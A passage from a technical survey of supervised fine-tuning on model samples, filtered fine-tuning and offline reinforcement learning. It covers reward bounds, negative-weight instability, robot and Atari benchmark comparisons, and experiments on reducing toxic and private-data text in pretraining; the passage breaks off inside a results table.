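Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three possible one-token answers to a question. The table shows the distribution that full-data SFT would move the model towards.

| Source of the pool | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The model, temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
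| The model, two likeliest tokens only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Another model (invented) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a low temperature favours answers that are already likely. Accuracy rises from 60% to 78% without any reward if the most likely answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 20% if the second most likely is correct. Truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling, has a similar but milder effect here.

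The null result does not hold over repeated epochs, because the optimum for a finite dataset is a model that reproduces the dataset rather than the policy that generated it. If a model trains on one sample per prompt until it has memorised them all, the memorised response to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3 is correct 30% of the time, so average accuracy doesn't change. But the chance of at least one correct response in eight attempts falls from 94% to 30%, because all eight attempts are now the same.

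A less obvious cause is dividing each response's loss by its length, as Le Roux and colleagues do in their experiments. Any weight that depends on the response acts as a reward, so when a model trains on its own samples, dividing by length rewards shorter responses. Discarding responses that hit a length limit has a similar effect.

These effects can be large. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They used no verifier or teacher, but did change the temperature and truncate the samples. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and five other models gained 2.1 to 7.5 points.

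Zhang and colleagues split the loss at each token into three parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\log K_\theta + (1 - T)\,H_{1/T}(\pi_\theta) + T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\theta,T}) + \text{constant}$$

$K_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the tokens kept after truncation, and $H_{1/T}$ measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. $q$ is the distribution that produced the samples, and $\pi_{\theta,T}$ is the current model's distribution over the kept tokens at temperature $T$. When $T = 1$ and there is no truncation, $K_\theta = 1$ and the first two parts vanish, leaving only the divergence from the original model, which starts at zero.

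Their explanation for the gain is that some positions in code have only one right token, while others have several that would work. Training on truncated samples removes stray tokens where only one is right and keeps the alternatives where several would work, which makes a higher test temperature safe. Tuning the original model's temperature didn't match the gain, since its score only ranged from 41.3% to 43.5%.

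One of their experiments doesn't fit the ideal theory. They sampled at temperature 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Fine-tuning on this near-gibberish still raised accuracy to 48.1%. A model that fitted those samples perfectly and then ran at temperature $t$ would behave exactly like the original model at temperature $2t$ with the same truncation, so in theory fine-tuning could not have added anything that changing the decoding settings couldn't. Either the temperature sweep missed the matching setting or the fine-tuned model did not end at its theoretical optimum. The second seems quite likely, since the instruct models made roughly eight passes over a small dataset, and real training runs can stop well short of the optimum or overshoot it.

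### Filtered SFT as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect filtered SFT with reinforcement learning through an old inequality. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$. If $R$ is one for a response that passes and zero otherwise, we can write this for a single prompt as an average over the pool:

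$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

This step assumes that the behaviour policy gives nonzero probability to every response the model can produce. If it doesn't, the right-hand side leaves out some rewarded responses and is too small, but it is still a valid lower bound.

For any positive number, $u \geq 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Substituting $u = \pi_\theta/\mu$ gives

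$$J(\theta) \geq p\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu^+}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu^+}[\log \mu(y)]\right)$$

Training affects only the term $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu^+}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which is the filtered SFT objective, so filtered SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Zhu and colleagues give the same derivation but drop the constants from their final statement, $J(\theta) \geq p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu^+}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$. Without them, the bound is trivially true, because a log-probability is never positive and the reward is never negative.

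With the constants kept, the bound simplifies to

$$J(\theta) \geq p\left(1 + \log\tfrac{1}{p} - \mathrm{KL}(\mu^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right)$$

and we can work out how loose it is.

| Pass rate | Reward at the start | Bound at the start | Reward at the filtered optimum | Bound at the filtered optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.330 |
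| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.056 |

The bound is exact when the model still matches the behaviour policy, and it loosens as the model moves away from that policy. It hardly loosens on easy prompts, but on hard ones it falls far below the true reward.

A loose bound does no harm if the model can reach the filtered optimum, which earns full reward. It can hurt when the model can't fit everything, because filtered SFT uses capacity to cover every acceptable answer when one would be enough. For example, a model that always gave response A to the train problem would pass every time, so reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward would have nothing to correct. Filtered SFT would give the same model an infinite loss for never producing B, which also passes and is in the pool.

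Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each kept response by $q/\mu$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the model in training. Keeping $q$ closer to the current model tightens the bound but makes the weights more variable, so the method limits how extreme they can get. It beat ordinary SFT when both were trained on the same curated reasoning data, and it reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

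A method with a tighter bound can still produce a worse model. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's, then train models on demonstrations with each method. With 10,000 mathematics examples, DFT averaged 27.8% and SFT 16.7%. With 10,000 medical questions and a different base model, DFT averaged 29.2%, below both SFT's 33.4% and the base model's 31.4%. They attribute the medical result to drift, because DFT concentrates on examples to which the model already assigns high probability. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model raised DFT's medical score to 42.0% and its mathematics score to 28.8%.

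If every response has a reward of one, $p$ is one and $\mu^+$ is just $\mu$, so the bound becomes $1 - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \| \pi_\theta)$. Maximising this bound is equivalent to full-data SFT. But the expected reward is then one for every model, so the bound contains no information about quality.

### Filtering also selects prompts

Consider two prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and ten samples each.

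| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of the full-data training set | 50% | 50% |
| Expected samples after filtering | 9 | 1 |
| Share of the filtered training set | 90% | 10% |
| Distance to the filtered optimum, nats | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| Total GRPO weight on passing samples | 3 | 3 |

Filtering leaves nine times as much data on the easy prompt, where the model has almost nothing to learn, as on the hard one. There is also a 35% chance that none of the hard prompt's ten samples passes, which would remove that prompt from training. Full-data and filtered SFT therefore differ in which prompts the model trains on as well as which answers it sees. How much this matters depends on how much pass rates vary across the pool's prompts.

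With unlimited capacity and data, the imbalance would be harmless, because the model could reach the right target on each prompt separately. Real models share parameters between prompts and stop training early, so the imbalance hurts their training, most of all on very hard prompts. Training can raise the lower bound on a prompt by at most $p\log(1/p)$, which is 0.09 for the easy prompt and 0.23 for the hard one, but only 0.05 for a prompt with a pass rate of 1%.

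Plain policy gradient starts with the same imbalance because its first expected update on these prompts is the same as filtered SFT's. But it keeps drawing new samples, so the hard prompt yields more passing responses as the model improves, while a fixed filtered set stays at nine to one. GRPO removes the imbalance from the start by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives each of the nine easy passes a weight of 0.33 and the single hard pass a weight of 3. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* similarly corrects SFT by subtracting the model's current success rate from the constant reward of one. Each easy pass would have a weight of 0.1 and the hard pass 0.9, for a total of 0.9 for each prompt.

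Le Roux and colleagues tried balancing the data directly. For each problem they sampled 64 solutions, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with incorrect ones. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% under uniform sampling. Their method also learns from incorrect solutions, and the change altered the ratio of correct to incorrect ones, so balancing the problems may not explain the whole four-point gain. The change helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where correct solutions were scarce and discarding any of them hurt training.

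### Why negative weights are unstable

Filtered SFT wastes the failed responses. The obvious way to use them is to give passing responses a weight of +1 and failing ones −1, but Le Roux and colleagues show that on a fixed pool this objective has no maximum:

$$\sum_{y \text{ passes}} \mu(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \text{ fails}} \mu(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The sum over failing responses can grow without limit, while the sum over passing ones can't exceed zero. If the model gives a failed response a probability of one in a million, $-\log \pi_\theta$ is 13.8, and at $10^{-100}$ it is 230. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by making one bad response less likely, long after that response has become too rare to matter, and the huge parameter changes damage the rest of the model's behavior. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on GSM8K, accuracy rose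 at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs no longer contained an answer in the required form. Drawing fresh samples from the current model avoids the problem because the model rarely produces a response it has already made unlikely, so training rarely pushes that response's probability down further.

Subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward links the signed objective to both kinds of SFT.

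| Constant $c$ | Weight if the response passes | Weight if it fails | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | signed weights |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | filtered SFT |
| −3 | 4 | 2 | a mild preference for passing responses |
| −99 | 100 | 98 | almost full-data SFT |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the constant $c$ adds $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \| \pi_\theta)$ to the loss, which pulls the model towards the behaviour policy $\mu$ when $c$ is negative. This divergence equals the full-data SFT loss up to a term that does not depend on $\theta$. Moving down the table therefore adds more full-data SFT, and stability improves because the model is less free to move away from the pool.

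On a model's own fresh samples, the full-data part has an expected gradient of zero, so every row of the table gives the same expected update at the first step, and only the noise differs. Negative weights can change the average direction of training only after the model has moved away from the policy that generated the pool. If a method with negative weights beats filtered SFT from the first updates, the cause is more likely to be lower noise or a different learning rate.

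Le Roux and colleagues propose TOPR, which multiplies the weight of each failed response by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, capped at one. The penalty starts at full strength and fades as the model stops producing the response. They prove that the objective is bounded above with this multiplier, but not if the multiplier has any floor above zero. Passing responses keep their full SFT weight, so that the model can quickly learn good answers to which it currently assigns low probability. RIFT's published formula lacks the division by $\mu$, so its penalty is tiny from the start.

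In the GSM8K experiments, TOPR clearly beat training on correct solutions only. It did best when correct solutions made up 10% to 20% of the total weight, whether the pool was 10% or 50% correct. Capping the multiplier made no difference to accuracy under default settings, because the default limit on the size of each update hid the instability of the uncapped version. With a looser limit and a pool that was 60% incorrect, the uncapped version left 31% of solutions badly formed, compared with 12% for the base model.

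### How the error grows with the length of the task

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known theory of how SFT compares with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset with rewards. The theory covers sequential decisions in general, such as moving a robot, and bounds how much less reward a trained policy earns than the best possible one.

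Their setting has a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and a dataset of $N$ recorded steps. $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which an action matters. They assume that no run can earn a total reward above one, as when a task simply succeeds or fails. They also assume that the data cover everything the best policy does. $C^*$ measures how well, as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain it. Data from the best policy itself have $C^* = 1$, and worse data have higher values. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

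$$\text{behaviour cloning: } \frac{(C^* - 1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

More data can't remove the behaviour-cloning error that comes from $C^* - 1$, because cloning reproduces the behaviour policy however large the dataset is. The offline reinforcement learning bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. It applies to an algorithm that deliberately underestimates the value of actions that are rare in the dataset.

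Filtering lowers $C^*$ by removing bad runs, but it also lowers $N$. Here are the bounds for 100 states, a horizon of 50 and 100,000 steps, if a filter keeps a tenth of the data and lowers $C^*$ to one.

| $C^*$ before filtering | Cloning all the data | Cloning the filtered data | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1.1 | 2.55 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

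The shortfall can't exceed one, so a bound of 2.55 guarantees nothing. With expert data, filtering makes the bound ten times worse, and Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do substantially better than cloning all of it. With noisier data, filtering improves the bound. $H$ multiplies both the benefit and the harm of filtering, so in these bounds the choice between full-data and filtered training doesn't depend on the task's length.

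Task length matters more for the comparison with offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues add a coverage condition that any state-action pair making up at least a fraction $b/H$ of the best policy's visits must make up at least a fraction $b$ of the data. They conclude that the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning on noisy data then grows with $\sqrt{H}$, while the shortfall of cloning grows with $H$, with or without a filter, even on expert data. But they get the $\sqrt{H}$ rate by setting $b$ to about $\sqrt{H}/N$. At that setting the bound no longer shrinks with more data, and its value is about $\sqrt{H}$, which is more than the largest possible shortfall. The bound is therefore not a useful guarantee, and it gives only weak support for the claim that offline reinforcement learning copes better with long tasks.

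It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. For text, a state is the prompt plus every token so far, so there are far too many states for the bounds to give useful numbers. Offline reinforcement learning can beat filtering partly because it can stitch together good parts of different failed runs, such as the first half of one route through a maze and the second half of another. The routes can be joined where they cross, but two responses never share a state again once they differ by a single token. A language model can therefore combine the good opening of one failed solution with the good ending of another only if it generalises between them, and these bounds don't cover generalisation.

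## Experiments in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning often compare full-data and filtered training, mostly on simulated robots and video games. Their fixed datasets contain recorded episodes. Each episode is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of the rewards. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores the rewards, so cloning a whole dataset is the counterpart of full-data SFT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as the first baseline for any offline study.

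Researchers began using filtered cloning, which imitates only the best episodes, as a separate baseline partly because they suspected that more complicated methods might beat full-data cloning simply by finding the good episodes and copying them. Only a comparison with filtered cloning can rule that out.

### The percentile cloning test

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) raised this suspicion about their own method in *Decision Transformer*. The method is a GPT-style model that predicts each action from recent states and actions and the return still to come. It trains on every episode, labelled with the return the episode earned, and at test time the user asks for a high return. AlpacaFarm's binary reward conditioning is a simple version of the same idea.

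To test whether the model was only imitating a good subset of the data, Chen and colleagues trained policies by behavior cloning on the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of each dataset, ranked by episode return. The robot tasks come from D4RL, a standard benchmark, except for Reacher, which the team added. Robot scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert, and Atari scores run from 0 to 100 for a professional player. A "medium" dataset comes from one policy that scores about a third as high as an expert, and a "medium-replay" dataset contains the experience an agent collected while training to that level.

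| Dataset | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| Hopper medium | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Walker medium | 78.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Reacher medium | 51.0 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 36.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 82.7 |
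| Walker medium-replay | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 | 66.6 |
| Reacher medium-replay | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Atari Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Atari Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Atari Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
| Atari Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

On the robot tasks, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, cloning everything averaged 39.5, and Decision Transformer averaged 54.9. (The paper prints 56.1 for Decision Transformer, which doesn't match the average of its own rows.) A simple filter therefore achieves most of Decision Transformer's gain over full-data cloning. In an extreme case, Reacher medium-replay, Decision Transformer scored 18.0 and full-data cloning scored 5.4, but cloning the top 10% scored 33.1.

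The ranking reverses on Atari, where cloning all the data beat cloning the top 10% in all four games. The differences on Breakout and Pong are large even given the variation across the three runs.

Chen and colleagues stress that percentile cloning isn't a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires testing policies in the environment, which defeats the purpose of learning offline. On the robot tasks, picking the best percentage for each dataset would give an average of 57.9, only 1.2 points more than always using 10%. But using 10% on Atari as well would give an average of 9.7 instead of 60.9.

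Decision Transformer has a similar hidden requirement, since someone has to choose its target return. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) complain that many offline RL researchers tune such settings with an unreported number of test runs, so the published scores partly reflect how much tuning each team did. They propose reporting performance at several fixed budgets of test episodes.

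### Which datasets favour which baseline

Chen and colleagues explain the contrast between D4RL and Atari by the amount of data. Their Atari datasets had 500,000 steps per game, 1% of what the original agent saw. But D4RL's medium-replay datasets were even smaller, at 25,000 to 400,000 steps, and filtering helped there. Filtering seems to help when it leaves enough data for the task. Atari probably requires more data because the policy has to learn to read images of the screen, while a robot's state is a short list of numbers. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) fits this explanation. It trained single models on large datasets from many Atari games, and keeping only the top 10% of episodes improved cloning.

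A tiny filtered set can be enough if the task is simple. Chen and colleagues trained agents on episodes of random actions in Key-to-Door, a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 episodes contain about 30 successes. Cloning all 1,000 gave a success rate of 1.4%, and cloning only the successes gave 69.9%.

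*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) provides the widest comparison. Its filter kept all successful episodes in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, and the top 10% of episodes by return elsewhere.

| Dataset | Contents | All data | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen complete | human demonstrations, all of which finish the whole task | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Kitchen mixed | demonstrations of parts of the task, never the whole sequence | 51.5 | 40.0 |
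| Kitchen partial | demonstrations, some of which finish the whole task | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| AntMaze | successful and failed attempts | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Locomotion, random | random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Locomotion, medium | one mediocre policy | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | an agent's experience during training | 26.9 | 59.7 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | half from a mediocre policy, half from an expert | 71.7 | 104.3 |

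Filtering Kitchen complete comes close to a size-matched control, which trains on a random subset as large as the filtered set. Every demonstration finishes the task, so they differ little in quality, and filtering mostly just discarded nine tenths of a small dataset. This lowered the score by 61 points. The medium locomotion data also come from a single source of fairly even quality, but they contain a million steps per task, and discarding 90% of them did not lower scores. None of these studies ran a real size-matched control, so on the other datasets we can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of losing data.

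Filtering helps when episodes differ a lot in quality and enough good ones remain to learn the task. If the episodes are all about equally good, full-data cloning is the safer baseline, and it is clearly stronger when data are scarce. Neither baseline is much use when all the episodes are bad, as in the random locomotion data.

Results from real robots fit this pattern. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) collected about 3,000 episodes on a robot arm using hand-written control programs that mostly succeeded. They argue that real datasets will usually look like this, because random or half-trained behaviour can damage a robot. On the task of picking up a glass lid and placing it on a target, cloning all 616 episodes scored 0.818, compared with 0.723 for the top half and 0.789 for both the top 70% and the top 90%. On the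 other three tasks, cloning all the data beat cloning the top 90% by 0.02 to 0.04.

These differences are small compared with the noise. The team normally tested each policy 12 times, or 36 times for the most important ones, and pick-and-place scores varied by about 0.2 between trials, so the gap of 0.095 between the full data and the top half has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Still, the direction is the same in every comparison, and it agrees with the bounds of Kumar and colleagues, which predict that filtering makes cloning worse on expert data. On all four tasks, the full-data policy also scored below the average episode in its training set. This suggests that the policies were limited more by how accurately they copied the data than by its quality, in which case discarding episodes could hardly help.

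### Conditioning on returns or filtering by them

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) reports the best-known result in favour of conditioning on returns. Its method, a modified form of return-conditioned cloning, averaged 67.0 on the three medium-replay locomotion datasets, compared with 59.7 for filtered cloning. Plain return-conditioned cloning scored only 47.1 in the same paper's tests. The researchers conditioned every policy on an expert's return, which was often far above any return in the data, and the plain version performed poorly with such high targets.

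Their method adds two things. A regulariser makes the policy keep copying the best episodes when the user asks for more than those episodes earned. The other addition trains more often on high-return episodes, using weights that approximate

$$q(r) \propto \frac{N_r}{N_r + K}\,\exp\left(-\frac{r^* - r}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $q(r)$ is the share of training spent on episodes with return $r$, $N_r$ is the number of such episodes, $r^*$ is the highest return, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants. If $K$ is large, each episode gets the same exponential weight as in reward-weighted regression, with $\kappa$ in the role of $\beta$. If $K$ is small, common returns no longer dominate just because they are common.

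Nguyen and colleagues justify these weights by a trade-off. Training on mediocre episodes biases the policy, but training on only a few good ones makes the result depend heavily on which ones the dataset happens to contain. Their most controlled test changed only the data, keeping the return-conditioned model and the regulariser fixed. Across nine datasets, soft weights averaged 76.5, equal weights 73.1, and a top-10% filter 71.8.

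The comparison with filtered cloning is much less clear-cut. Nguyen and colleagues took filtered cloning's score of 59.7 from Emmons and colleagues instead of running the method themselves. On the medium-expert datasets, filtered cloning was slightly ahead, at 104.3 against 102.9. When another team later ran it on the medium-replay tasks, it averaged 69.4, which is higher than the 67.0 that Nguyen and colleagues had presented as the better score.

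That later result comes from *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025). The paper responds to *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023), which compared Decision Transformer with full-data cloning and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that learns cautious estimates of each action's value. In that comparison, Decision Transformer performed best when rewards were sparse (given only at the end of an episode). Omori and colleagues followed the same set-up and added filtered cloning.

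| Method | D4RL locomotion, nine datasets | Robomimic, two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 38.7 | 0.45 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 0.30 |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 | 0.86 |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 0.89 |
| Decision Transformer on filtered data | 72.9 | 0.91 |

For D4RL, each episode's whole return was moved to its last step, and only the top 10% of episodes were kept. Robomimic is a set of robot-arm tasks scored by success rate. The two tasks used here were lifting a cube and moving objects from a bin into containers. Only successful episodes were kept, which made up 16% of the data for lifting and 18% for moving objects.

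Filtering adds 39.5 points on D4RL ($S - F$), and Decision Transformer scores 2.8 points lower than filtered cloning ($M - S = -2.8$). Filtered cloning won on seven of the nine datasets, but if the published spreads are across the five training runs, the difference in averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points and could be due to chance. The two methods are more accurately described as tied, although Decision Transformer had about twice as many parameters and took three times as long to train.

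Omori and colleagues have a good explanation for the tie. When an episode either succeeds or fails, its return only indicates which of the two happened. With unlimited data, a model conditioned on success would then learn $\mu^+$, the behaviour policy conditioned on success, which is also the optimum of filtered cloning. Any advantage of conditioning has to come from what the model learns from failures and applies elsewhere. Emmons and colleagues saw something similar with a smaller return-conditioned network trained on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking. A target return of 100 produced an actual return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105, because the network could imitate either group of episodes but nothing in between.

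The full-data baseline is also surprisingly unstable from one team to another.

| Dataset | Baseline | Chen and colleagues | Emmons and colleagues | Omori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | all data | 4.3 | 36.6 | 9.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | top 10% | 40.8 | 40.6 | 41.8 |
| Walker medium-expert | all data | 36.6 | 107.5 | 38.0 |
| Walker medium-expert | top 10% | not reported | 109.0 | 109.2 |

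The filtered scores agree closely, but the gain from filtering on Walker medium-expert is 1.5 points in one paper and 71 in another. Emmons and colleagues tuned their cloning baselines as thoroughly as their own method. They used a wider network than Omori and colleagues and batches of 16,384 examples instead of 100. Different releases of the datasets may explain some of the gap, but weak tuning of full-data cloning has probably exaggerated the benefit of filtering in some of this literature.

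### What doesn't carry over to language models

Simulated walking robots start every episode in nearly the same position, so ranking episodes by return mostly selects for better behaviour, but ranking a language model's samples by reward also selects for easier prompts. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studies reweighting for deterministic environments with random starting states. This setting is closer to text generation, where the prompt varies but each token changes the state predictably.

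The robot policies also started from random weights and had to learn everything from the dataset. A pretrained language model can already write, so training on less data should usually lower its score by less than the 61 points lost on Kitchen complete. AlpacaFarm's similar scores with 10,000 and 52,000 demonstrations suggest this.

Mixed data may also do less harm in full-data SFT of language models than in full-data cloning for robots. For the kitchen and locomotion tasks, Emmons and colleagues used policies that output a single bell curve over continuous actions. If half the episodes steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, such a policy may learn to drive straight into it. A language model can give each of two different tokens a probability of one half and then continue from whichever is sampled.

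The need to test in the environment to choose the right percentage is a much weaker objection for text, because running a few hundred held-out prompts through a verifier is safe and takes little compute. A team can try several thresholds, as long as it gives the other methods the same amount of tuning.

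## Experiments on toxic text and other unwanted behaviour

A robot that copies a low-return episode usually just does its task badly, but low-reward text may contain insults, private details or cheating. A model that fits the whole pool of samples will reproduce these about as often as they occur there. Filtering usually lowers that rate, but a filtered dataset can still teach the behaviour developers wanted to remove, because a score rarely captures everything they care about. Much of the evidence comes from pretraining, which uses the same loss as SFT but starts from random weights, so the effects could be smaller in fine-tuning.

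### Pretraining with human preferences

Korbak and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 Small, on 3.32 billion tokens, about the most efficient amount of data for a model of that size. Each of their three tasks had an automatic scorer.

| Task | Training data | What lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection | the probability that a sentence is toxic, according to a classifier called Detoxify |
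| Personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | violations of the PEP8 style guide, per character |

The baseline maximises the likelihood of every document, so it is the pretraining counterpart of full-data SFT. Besides filtering and reward-weighted regression, the team tested three other objectives. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score, and then trains on everything with the ordinary loss. At test time, the prompt begins with the "good" marker. Advantage-weighted regression subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one before computing the exponential weight. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of acceptable segments and lowers the probability of each token $x_j$ in unacceptable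 ones:

$$\sum_{\text{acceptable}} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\text{unacceptable}} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum can't exceed zero, so this objective avoids the runaway behaviour of plain negative weights.

The team then drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for the baseline and 0.0011 for conditional training, a reduction of about 92%. Filtering had the best or second-best score on every task and beat conditional training on Python style. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but helped little on the other two tasks, and the two weighted losses improved only slightly on the baseline.

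The weighted losses probably did badly because their weights differed too little between good and bad samples. On toxicity, the reward runs from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so reward-weighted regression gave a certainly toxic sentence 37% of the weight of a clean one. On personal data, $\beta$ was 10 and the penalty per character is a small fraction, so all the weights were close to one and the method was almost identical to the baseline. The team chose these settings after a search, so larger differences in weight may have reduced capability too much. On toxicity, both weighted losses also used batches 16 times as large as the baseline's. With the same number of tokens, they made a sixteenth as many updates, which could itself have made the models worse.

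Conditional training did much better here than the similar method in AlpacaFarm, probably because the labels were more informative. A toxic sentence looks quite different from a clean one, whereas AlpacaFarm's noisy labels distinguished between two similar answers from the same model.

Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the models' outputs, so a model that had learned to avoid only the kinds of insult Detoxify detects would have scored just as well. The drop to 0.0011 is therefore good evidence that training can lower the score, but weaker evidence that it removes text that people would call toxic.

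Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts intended to provoke the unwanted behaviour, building on the most successful prompts over ten rounds. Models trained with conditional training or filtering resisted these prompts much better than the baseline. But every model's score worsened over the rounds without clearly levelling off, so neither method had removed the behaviour entirely.

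### What filtering cost

The filtered model was trained on as many tokens as the baseline, but they came from several passes over a smaller set of documents. Any loss of capability could come from the repetition, the missing documents, or both. None of the models was trained on a random subset of the same size with the same number of repeats, which would have separated these effects.

The toxicity filter was also strict. It discarded any document whose sentences had an average toxicity probability above 0.00078. One sentence with a 2% probability would be enough to exclude a 20-sentence document, so the filter must have removed a lot of harmless text.

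The main measure of capability is the KL divergence from GPT-3, or from the code model Codex on the Python task, which measures how badly a model predicts text that the larger model wrote. The team acknowledges that this measure favours the baseline. GPT-3 learned to imitate all of its training data, so some of its samples will contain offensive language or personal details, and a model that has learned to avoid these scores worse.

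On this measure, filtering did worse than any other method for personal data and Python style. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering was the only alternative that matched the baseline when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than the baseline at predicting the last word of a passage. So it seems a method can do much worse on the divergence measure without losing much useful ability.

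The team also tried training on everything first and correcting the model afterwards. On personal data, conditional training gave a score of 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used for only the second half of training, and 0.0023 when used for only the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so a short SFT stage might leave more of the original behaviour in place.

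### When later training reverses the result

Few people use a base model directly, and one that writes more toxic text may be easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding toxic text to a clean dataset. They trained Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abusive posts. The forum made up 0% to 25% of the data, and they trained on each mixture twice. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two toxicity benchmarks, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and rated the results from 0 to 100 with a commercial classifier.

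| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity, clean data | Real Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
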